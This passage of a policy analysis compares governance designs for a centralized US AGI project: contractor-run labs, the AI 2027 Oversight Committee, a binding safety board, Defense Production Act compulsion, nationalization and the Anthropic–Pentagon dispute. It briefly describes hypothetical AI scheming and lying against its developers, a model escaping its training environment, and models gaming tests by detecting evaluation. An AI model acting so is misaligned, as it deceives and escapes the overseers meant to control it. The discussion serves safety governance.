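The government already has legal arrangements for supervising private experts. In a footnote, the Harrises suggest that the Department of Energy could sponsor a consortium of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to oversee the project. An FFRDC is a research organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs for a sponsoring agency. RAND and MITRE each run several. An FFRDC gets unusual access to government information. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with companies for other federal work. The sponsor reviews the arrangement at least every five years.

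A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) would suit a watchdog well, because it can usually pay technical experts more than the civil service can and would have no AI product to sell. Its findings would not bind anyone, though, unless the department acted on them. A frontier lab would have trouble becoming an FFRDC because it makes its money from products based on the same research.

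The government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is a closer model for the lab. Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories work this way, and all sixteen are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The department owns the site and the machines, sets the mission and controls the budget. The contractor hires the scientists and manages the work, much as contractors did for the Army in the 1940s.

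A department that owns the laboratory can replace the contractor without moving the work. After security and management failures at Los Alamos, the Energy Department opened the contract to competing bids. In 2006 a consortium took over from the University of California, which stayed on as a partner. The Harrises' plan does not clearly give the department this power, because companies and their investors might own the computers.

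Los Alamos is also a rough precedent for the delay case. In July 2004, its director suspended nearly all work after disks of classified data appeared to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, and some work did not resume until 2005. The director worked for the contractor, so a private operator can halt work even at a federal laboratory. The decision was presumably easier because no competitor was about to overtake Los Alamos.

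The main obstacle to using this arrangement for AGI is cost. The government would have to build or buy enough data centers to train frontier models, and the Harrises brought in private investors because they doubted Congress would pay.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

Another way to share control is to put officials and executives on the same committee, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it builds superintelligence. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the team aimed to be as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. The committee is therefore best read as a worked example.

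In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at first makes most of its own decisions. In July 2027 it releases a model to the public a week after giving it to outside evaluators, even though their early results suggest that it is extremely dangerous. Britain has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as external use only, so the British learn nothing about the better models it uses internally. In August, the company and the US government agree to set up an emergency system for shutting down any data center where someone detects something suspicious.

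In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, the model the company's research now depends on, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. The White House then amends an existing defense contract to create the Oversight Committee, which brings several government employees into the company's management alongside its leaders. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive, but back off after intense protests from employees.

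The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. At this point the story splits into two endings:

- In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The model secretly designs a successor that serves its own interests, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030.
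- In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down.

The committee hears the same case in both endings, so the result depends on how two members vote. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not say how the officials and the executives voted, so readers cannot tell which group would be more careful. They also do not say what would happen if the ten members split 5–5.

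The committee gains power in the slowdown ending. After the president merges OpenBrain's main American rivals into the project, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. Under the revised Spec, the committee's formal orders outrank those of any individual leader. Members can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the models, which makes it harder for any of them to plot with a superintelligent adviser.

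A president with one vote on this committee could be outvoted. But presidents can dismiss most senior officials in the executive branch, so this one could probably count on the government's votes. With equal numbers on each side, the president would then need only one executive's vote to win. Some decisions may not require a vote. In February 2028, for example, the president chooses a strategy for defeating China after only consulting the committee.

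Members also disagree about the 2028 election, because the latest model would make an excellent campaign adviser. They settle on equal access for both major parties, partly on principle and partly because a disgruntled member might go public. In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue that the committee would eventually have to surrender its power to democratic institutions or use its AI to subvert them.

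They do not recommend the arrangement. They endorse the decision to slow down, but not many of the other choices in that ending. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026), which is close to the opposite of entrusting it to one committee.

The scenario also assumes that one American company is well ahead. By early 2026 several seemed to be competing for the lead, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes. In that later scenario from the same group, OpenBrain has two rivals only one month behind. A committee inside one company would then find it much harder to vote for a pause, since it would have no authority over the other two.

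### The two test cases

The table covers three designs: the Harrises' plan, a contractor-operated laboratory that trains an AGI model, and the Oversight Committee in its original form. Several entries are inferences.

| | Gladstone AI's plan | Contractor-operated laboratory | *AI 2027* committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Company, with sign-off from several leaders for major runs | Contractor, within the department's program | Company, under the committee |
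| Who stops? | Unspecified | Department or contractor | Committee, by majority vote |
| Who holds the weights? | Unspecified | Department, on its own machines | Company |
| Who decides use? | Unspecified; a nuclear-style chain of command for dangerous uses | Department or president, if the contract gives the government the model | Committee, by majority vote |
| Who can dismiss the leadership? | Unspecified | Department can replace the contractor | Unclear; the White House considers it and backs off |

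In the delay case, the Harrises' principles favor waiting. The Harrises want the project to pursue superintelligence only after securing its research, because faster progress in a poorly secured lab could help China as much as the United States. They also want the ability to halt development after signs of a serious breach, or if evidence suggests that a superintelligence would be too hard to control. But their top priority is a substantial lead over China, so the head of strategy could reasonably argue for going ahead.

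Whether that case succeeded would depend on how many signatures the run needed and whether the company respected the result. If private investors owned the computers and the Energy Department only supervised, officials might know why a run should wait and still be unable to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse would address this by having Congress give a board legal authority over new training runs. At a contractor-operated laboratory, the department could order the contractor to stop and, if necessary, shut off the machines.

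The *AI 2027* committee could settle the delay case with a quick vote, but it might have trouble deciding what to postpone, because by the summer of 2027 OpenBrain has switched from giant training runs to almost continuous training. The committee's most important vote is on whether to keep using an existing model internally.

Suppose the government wants to deploy a model for a military use that the company refuses. The Harrises want the project to answer ultimately to elected representatives, as the military does, so they presumably would not give the company a veto. But the company's employees would run the model every day, and the plan has no procedure for handling a refusal. If the company wanted to release a model and officials objected, the outcome would depend on who had the power to certify that the project could sell it securely. The Energy Department would be in a stronger position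 at its own laboratory, provided the contract gave the department the model's weights.

On the enlarged *AI 2027* committee, executives and officials might hold equal numbers of votes and deadlock. A deadlock would probably block a public release but might allow internal use to continue, since neither side would have the votes to end it. Transparency among the members would not protect outsiders either. In May 2028 of the scenario, the project releases a superhuman model with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI, and nobody tells the public about the instructions.

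## A government-run project with a binding oversight board

The Harrises did not specify how many people would have to approve a training run or what would happen if a company ignored them. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is much more specific. It proposes that the government run the project and that a board of technical experts have the legal power to refuse each major step.

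The design draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It assumes that the government has already centralized AGI development, by agreement or compulsion. Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear safety advantage in centralization. A company that has promised to stop at some danger threshold is under pressure to weaken that promise when a competitor pulls ahead, whereas a single project can apply one threshold to everyone, at least within the United States.

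### The board's members and powers

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a selection process much like that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Members of the AGI board would be civilians who specifically understood catastrophic AI risks. Machine learning publications alone would not be enough, because many researchers in the field have never studied these risks.

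The nuclear board can only recommend, but an act of Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding. It would have two main powers:

- to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of compute
- to approve or refuse the use of a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research

The board's second power would apply to decisions to use an existing model to develop its successor. The board would also approve a plan for automated research, with a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thirtyfold speed-up might require thirty times as many hours of human review.

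A simple majority could make minor, reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test. Decisions that might be irreversible, such as putting a new model to use inside the project, would need a supermajority.

### Reports, pauses and safety cases

Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. They would also report each time effective compute grew by a set amount and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Using several triggers is sensible because each can miss things another would catch. With quarterly reports alone, for example, a dangerous skill that a model acquired a week after one report might go unreported for nearly three months.

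The reports would go to the board, designated officials in the executive branch, and two internal teams that check the project's work. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a system modeled on CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

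Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run by calling a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any Toyota production line worker can pull to stop the line.

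If anyone can stop a run for an hour, a spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse that power. The project could instead let staff request a pause and have the internal teams review requests quickly, but that might be too slow in an emergency. The risk of abuse seems acceptable, since an hour is a tiny part of a run that lasts months.

The project would also stop at planned checkpoints before and after pretraining, before internal deployment, and before the model gets access to new systems, data or compute. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The burden of proof would be on the team, so the board could refuse without proving that the step is dangerous.

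### Audit, risk monitoring and dissent

An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. For instance, it would look for cases where a model passed its tests because it detected that it was being tested. Ordinary government auditors probably lack the expertise for this job, so Congress might create a special inspector general, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

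At each checkpoint, a separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but it would have no part in deciding which risks to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that people who did both might skew the estimates to suit their decisions, particularly if they thought China was close behind.

Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could use a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each case and tries to resolve it. The employee can stay anonymous by sending a representative, and can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that employees at other agencies have sometimes been punished for dissent despite formal bans on retaliation, and that current whistleblower law may not cover such channels.

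### One training run through the procedure

The table follows an imaginary run, with invented dates, probabilities and votes. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large a supermajority should be, so the example requires four votes out of five. On a five-member board, a three-fifths rule would be the same as a simple majority.

| Day | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technical team asks to train a model with four times the effective compute of the last one. The risk team puts the chance of losing control before the next checkpoint at 0.2 percent, and the board's limit is 0.5 percent. | Board approves, 4–1 |
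| 45 | Effective compute passes a preset mark, so the team tests the partly trained model and reports the results. | None needed |
| 58, 2 a.m. | An engineer sees the model trying to break out of its training environment. | Engineer halts the run |
| 58, 3 a.m. | The audit and risk teams read the engineer's report and find it credible. | Senior staff extend the pause |
| 58, 8 a.m. | The board meets. Three members want to resume and two do not. | Run stays paused |
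| 80 | The team explains what happened and presents a new safety case. | Board resumes the run, 5–0 |
| 120 | Pretraining ends. | Board approves further training, 4–1 |
| 150 | The team asks to use the finished model for research on both safety and capabilities. | Board allows only safety research |

On day 58, a majority of the board wanted to continue and lost. If the members cannot agree, the project waits.

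The weak point is the 0.2 percent figure, because nobody has reliable methods for estimating such a risk from AI. Reactor designers have established methods for showing, as the NRC requires, that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that AI has no comparable methods, and adds that researchers cannot yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Following the rules would therefore probably delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should accept the delay, but a president who had started the project to beat China might not.

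### The president's power to remove officials

The president could order an immediate halt to any run. The data centers would have no outside network connection, so the order would go through the same designated employee who handled halts by staff. But starting a run would require the board's consent, so a president who wanted to go ahead without it would have to persuade its members or replace them. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say who could remove them.

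Until recently, Congress might have protected the board's members by letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The law gave this protection to the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law. In March 2025, President Trump fired its two Democratic members anyway, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

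In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal at will was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to give commissioners this protection.

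The ruling probably covers the AGI board. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the justices considered executive power to include issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and filing lawsuits for the government. A board that supervised only a federal project might do none of these to a private party, so its lawyers could argue that the ruling does not apply. That argument looks weak, because deciding what a federal project may do seems closer to the president's job than regulating a private company is.

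The justices left more room for job protections at bodies that only investigate or inform, so Congress might be able to protect the members of an advisory board from being fired, but not those of a board with a veto. If so, the members would lose their job security because of the binding authority that Hastings-Woodhouse adds to the nuclear board's model.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The Congressional Research Service explains that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition." An AGI board would have no such tradition. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

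Hastings-Woodhouse considers the NRC's commission perhaps the closest analogy to the AGI board because its decisions are binding. In June 2025, a year before the Slaughter ruling, Trump fired one of its Democratic members, former chairman Christopher Hanson. Hanson said the president had acted without cause and against existing law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction," as Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports. Hanson did not challenge the decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a new chair and full commission, NRC enters 2026* (2026).

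Congress still has some ways to make a board harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. The wording of the voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose the president wants a training run, the board splits 3–2 in favor, and the president fires the two members who voted no:

- If the law requires four votes, the three remaining members cannot approve the run. The president has to get at least one new member through the Senate.
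- If the law requires two thirds of the members in office, the three can approve the run the same afternoon.

The first rule is better for a board meant to resist pressure, although a Senate controlled by the president's party might confirm a replacement quickly. Neither rule would help if members voted yes because they expected to lose their jobs for voting no.

The other safeguards have a similar problem. Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so a special inspector general for AGI might be fired too. The Congressional Research Service adds that the reasoning in *Slaughter* may affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Those protections would presumably matter to an engineer deciding whether to halt a run.

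### Could the board enforce a refusal?

The board would not own the chips, pay the staff or command the guards. Even the employee who carried out the pauses it ordered would work for the project. If the project's managers started a run the board had refused, the board might be able to do little except object.

Hastings-Woodhouse relies mainly on the act of Congress, which would make such a run illegal. The board would also have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors on site, so hiding a large run from it would be hard. In case a group inside the project tries to seize power, the project would prepare plans that might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These plans might work against a rogue manager but would not help much against a president, who commands the military.

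The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already has a legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities it oversees, but by October 2025 it had only one of its five members left, and Trump had nominated nobody since returning to office, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that without new members the board would lose its power to make formal safety recommendations by January.

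In July 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the Energy Department had explicitly denied eight of its access requests in six months. The board called its access problems the most significant in its history. It had been unable to review the safety of electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the dispute was still going on at the Nevada nuclear site.

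The department's reasons would be easy to reuse in an AGI project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote to the energy secretary in April that some officials had cited the board's lack of a quorum. Others had stopped cooperating with the Pantex review while they considered whether it fell within the board's jurisdiction. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the AGI board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits that the two can't be clearly separated. Managers who wanted to avoid a board vote could therefore call a training run a strategic matter.

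An AGI board would have one advantage over the nuclear board, because the project would need the AGI board's vote before each new stage. The Energy Department can keep working when the nuclear board has too few members to act. If officials obeyed the law, a president who left the AGI board's seats empty would halt the project.

Congress could strengthen the board further by forbidding anyone to spend federal money on a run that the board had not approved. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided can face criminal charges, so this ban might deter them more than a general duty to respect the board would. Splitting the encrypted weights among several people, as Forethought proposes for the founding countries in its design, could also let board members physically block the use of a stored model.

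### Staff and chips from the companies

The labs would have no seats on the board under this design. Its members could instead come from independent research groups such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The project would still need nearly everything the labs have, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects it might draft many or even most of their employees.

Government laboratories could not easily do the work alone. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity grew from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, while the capacity of public-sector clusters grew 1.8-fold. At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity rises by half every year.

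The leading labs' computing power has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. A government laboratory that started with as much compute as OpenAI and grew at the public-sector rate would have less than half of OpenAI's compute a year later.

The government also spends far less on AI than private investors do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put about 14 times as much, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025 alone. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission may eventually narrow the gap in compute.

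A government in a hurry would therefore have to rent or take over existing data centers. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The top labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the project might get a good deal of compute from the cloud companies without shutting down a lab.

The talent gap is harder to measure but might take longer to close, because the government can rent data centers but cannot make researchers stay. Many earn far more than federal pay scales allow, and some are foreign nationals who might not get a security clearance. This helps explain why participants in the IAPS forecast gave a project run by a government lab from beginning to end only a 4 percent chance. A centralized project would more likely employ the labs' researchers as contractors on government-controlled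 machines.

Companies might ask for a share in later civilian use of AGI in return for their staff and chips. Hastings-Woodhouse says AGI would have benefits far beyond the military but does not discuss who would have the right to sell it. Who had that right would affect how willingly the companies cooperated and, as with the investors in the Harrises' plan, how hard they pressed for quick approval.

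### The two test cases

The right-hand column assumes that the president can dismiss board members at will and get replacements confirmed. Several entries are inferences.

| | Board as designed | President can replace the board |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Project, with a supermajority of the board | President, through willing members |
| Who stops? | Any technical employee for a short time; board or president for longer | President; others only as long as the president agrees |
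| Who holds the weights? | Government | Government |
| Who decides use? | Board on technical safety; executive branch on strategy | President |
| Who can dismiss the leadership? | Unspecified | President |

Delaying the run is easier here than in most designs because nobody has to order it. The safety results are ambiguous, so the technical team probably cannot make a convincing safety case, and without one the run does not start. An intelligence division would handle the possible theft of the weights and would have a plan ready for negotiating with whoever had them. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps this division apart from the developers so that it has no reason to exaggerate a rival's progress.

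The president might think the theft made speed essential and fire the members who refused. If the rule required four votes, the firings could easily lengthen the delay. Hanson's replacement at the NRC took office nearly six months after the firing, and a vacancy that long would hold up the run for about twice the three months the president wanted to avoid.

In the deployment case, the company has no copy of the model to withhold or release. If the military wanted to use the model over the objections of the company's researchers, the researchers could use the dissent channel or resign. The board could refuse to connect an unreliable model to a weapons system, but it probably could not refuse a use that was technically safe and objectionable for other reasons. Anthropic's objection to domestic mass surveillance, for instance, would fall mostly outside the board's authority, because a model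 might carry out surveillance exactly as its operators intended.

A company that wanted to sell the model to the public would need the government's permission. Hastings-Woodhouse's list of checkpoints does not include public release, although the board could order a halt to any deployment it considered unsafe. If the board had no safety objection but the president wanted to keep the model secret, the company could not force its release.

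## Compelling or nationalizing a lab

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a project that already has the companies' researchers and chips, and says only in a footnote that the government might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get them from companies that refused. The DPA, which is also the law behind the priority ratings in the 2024 commission's plan, lets the president make a company accept an order it does not want. Nationalization goes further because the government takes the lab itself or its model.

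### Forcing a lab to accept a contract

Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The company must be able to do the work, and the government pays for it.

That is a low bar, and recent presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced $42 million in DPA money in October 2026 for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. But a lab that received an unwanted order would probably sue, which pipeline companies rarely do over a subsidy.

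The lab's best arguments might come from the Commerce Department's rules. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may turn down a rated order in several situations, including these:

- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

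Suppose the Pentagon orders a lab to hand over the weights of an unreleased model, with no limits on use. The lab could reply that it sells access to models but never their weights, that every customer must accept a usage policy, and that this model is only for internal research. The Commerce Department could direct the lab to accept the order anyway. A court would then have to decide whether a law that gives priority to government orders can force a company to sell something it has never sold.

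Willfully disobeying an order is a crime, with maximum penalties of a $10,000 fine and one year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the prison term might worry its executives more. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply.

The act does not cover employment contracts, so the president can order a lab to deliver a model but cannot order its researchers to build one.

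### Cutting off rival training runs

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government project could use this power to take so much of the country's compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would remain privately owned, but the result might be close to nationalization.

The allocation power is broader than a priority rating. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can make a company reserve capacity, limit how much of a material it uses for a given purpose, or forbid a particular use of a facility. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. Read literally, the rules would also let officials forbid a data center from running large training jobs for anyone outside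 the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that others dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One difficulty is that the project might not need enough chips to leave rivals short of them. If American data centers held 10 million advanced chips, the project needed 6 million, and a rival could train a competitive model on 500,000, the remaining chips would be enough for eight rivals. To stop them all, officials would have to keep more than 3.5 million chips from them that the project had no use for, and justify this to a judge as necessary for national defense.

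The act also requires the president to make two findings before controlling the civilian market for a material. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced chips might well qualify. But the Commerce Department's rules add that an allocation order should not deprive any company of a disproportionate share of the civilian market, and a ban on rival training runs would more or less do that.

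More broadly, courts might be skeptical because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses an old law to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to supply the Korean War. A judge could accept that it covers chips and still doubt that it lets a president decide who may develop AI. President Biden's 2023 order on frontier models also relied on the DPA, but only to make companies report what they were doing.

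The act probably lets the government give a national project priority access to compute. The legal case for using it to ban frontier training in general looks much weaker, unless the country were at war or close to it, when judges tend to defer to presidents.

### An act that expires on December 11

The DPA is in force, but most of it, including the powers to compel and allocate, expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. Congress has extended it for short periods before, moving the deadline from January to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A later draft bill proposed December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill Congress passed extended the act (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and the president signed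 it on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

Another extension seems likely, since both parties use the act, but it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It could lapse again during a crisis in which a president planned to rely on it.

Congress may also narrow the act. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but allow compulsory orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in March would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus a possible 180 days. The emergency condition might not restrain a president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The time limit could matter more, because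 a ban on rival training runs would have to end within about 18 months, even if the project had not finished.

### Can a president seize a lab?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that the army needed steel and that the Constitution gave him the power to seize the mills. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it did not. Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

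Courts now usually judge presidential power by the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI lab today would probably be in a weak position. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

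The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. Truman had this power in 1952 but chose not to use it because the procedure was too slow. It applies only to articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the military or the atomic energy program, a description that fits a general-purpose model poorly. Government lawyers might still invoke it if they had no better option.

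Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law. It did something similar in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country and promised to compensate private owners. A similar law for AGI could forbid companies to hold the weights of models above some level of capability. The weights would be harder to collect than uranium, since a company could hand over one copy and keep another.

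### What compensation would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally award fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so model weights probably would too.

In early 2026, investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. Those valuations quickly went out of date, so $1 trillion is a reasonable round figure for the price of one leading lab. That is more than half of annual federal discretionary spending, or about $7,500 per American household. If the government borrowed that amount at 4 percent, it would pay $40 billion a year in interest, though the lab's profits might cover some of that.

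The government would not have to take the whole company. Courts generally measure compensation by what the owner loses rather than what the government gains, which makes some kinds of taking much cheaper than others. The table uses an imaginary lab worth $1 trillion, with a new model that would earn it $50 billion in its first year.

| What the government takes | What the owners lose | Rough compensation |
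|---|---|---|
| The whole company | Everything | $1 trillion |
| All use of the new model for a year | A year's profit from it | $50 billion |
| A copy of the weights, while the lab keeps selling the model | Government sales, and some security | Perhaps a few billion dollars |

A copy of the model would give officials most of what they need to deploy it, at a tiny fraction of the price of nationalizing the lab. But it would not give them the researchers or any authority over the next training run.

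The lab's owners would dispute the valuation, and a 10 percent disagreement over a $1 trillion company would amount to $100 billion. The closer a lab came to AGI, the harder it would be to price. Its owners would say they were about to control the most valuable technology in history, while the government would say nobody knew whether the technology would work. Judges could settle the price after the government took the lab, because courts do not usually stop a taking that Congress has authorized if the owners can sue for payment.

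### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argue that the government is unlikely to take over the labs outright. They expect officials to use more policy levers as their security worries grow, so that regulation gradually becomes hard to tell apart from control, and to nationalize a lab only as a last resort. The IAPS forecast, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, describes their analysis as thoughtful but notes that it rests on their own intuitions and gives no probabilities.

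The table gives examples of such levers. The government has already used or threatened several of them.

| Lever | Effect on training | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing rules | Officials learn about a run | Officials learn what a model can do |
| Security clearances and site rules | Limit who can work on a model | Limit who can use it internally |
| Limits on compute | Can block a run | Can limit how widely a lab runs a model |
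| Approval before release | None directly | Can block public release, but perhaps not internal use |
| Export controls | Little | Can block use abroad or by foreign nationals |
| Procurement terms and blacklists | Little | Affect use by the government and its contractors |
| DPA orders | Can set a deadline for ordered work | Might force a lab to supply a model |
| Board seats or special shares | Depends on the votes attached | Depends on the votes attached |

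The government can use most of these levers to stop or slow a lab's work, but few to make a lab do anything. A government that had used nearly all of them might therefore be able to block every training run and still be unable to start one. That would be enough for officials mainly worried about safety but would frustrate those who wanted to beat China.

Regulating a lab before buying it could also lower the price. If export controls and release rules cut a lab's value from $1 trillion to $600 billion, the government might offer $600 billion. Courts try to ignore changes in value that a planned taking itself causes, so the owners would argue that the earlier rules were part of the plan. That would be hard to prove if several agencies had made the rules over five years, each for its own reasons.

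### Hegseth's threat to Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the closest so far to a real case of compelling a lab over deployment. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces the dispute to fall 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

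On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or might instead use the DPA to declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the Pentagon would be calling the same company both necessary and dangerous.

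The Pentagon chose the label and applied it twice, under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in a brief.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| February 27 | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove them within 180 days |
| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocks one designation |
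| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit declines to block the other while the case continues |
| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion on the small site Bot Mutiny, reports the March order and its 180-day limit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports the April ruling.

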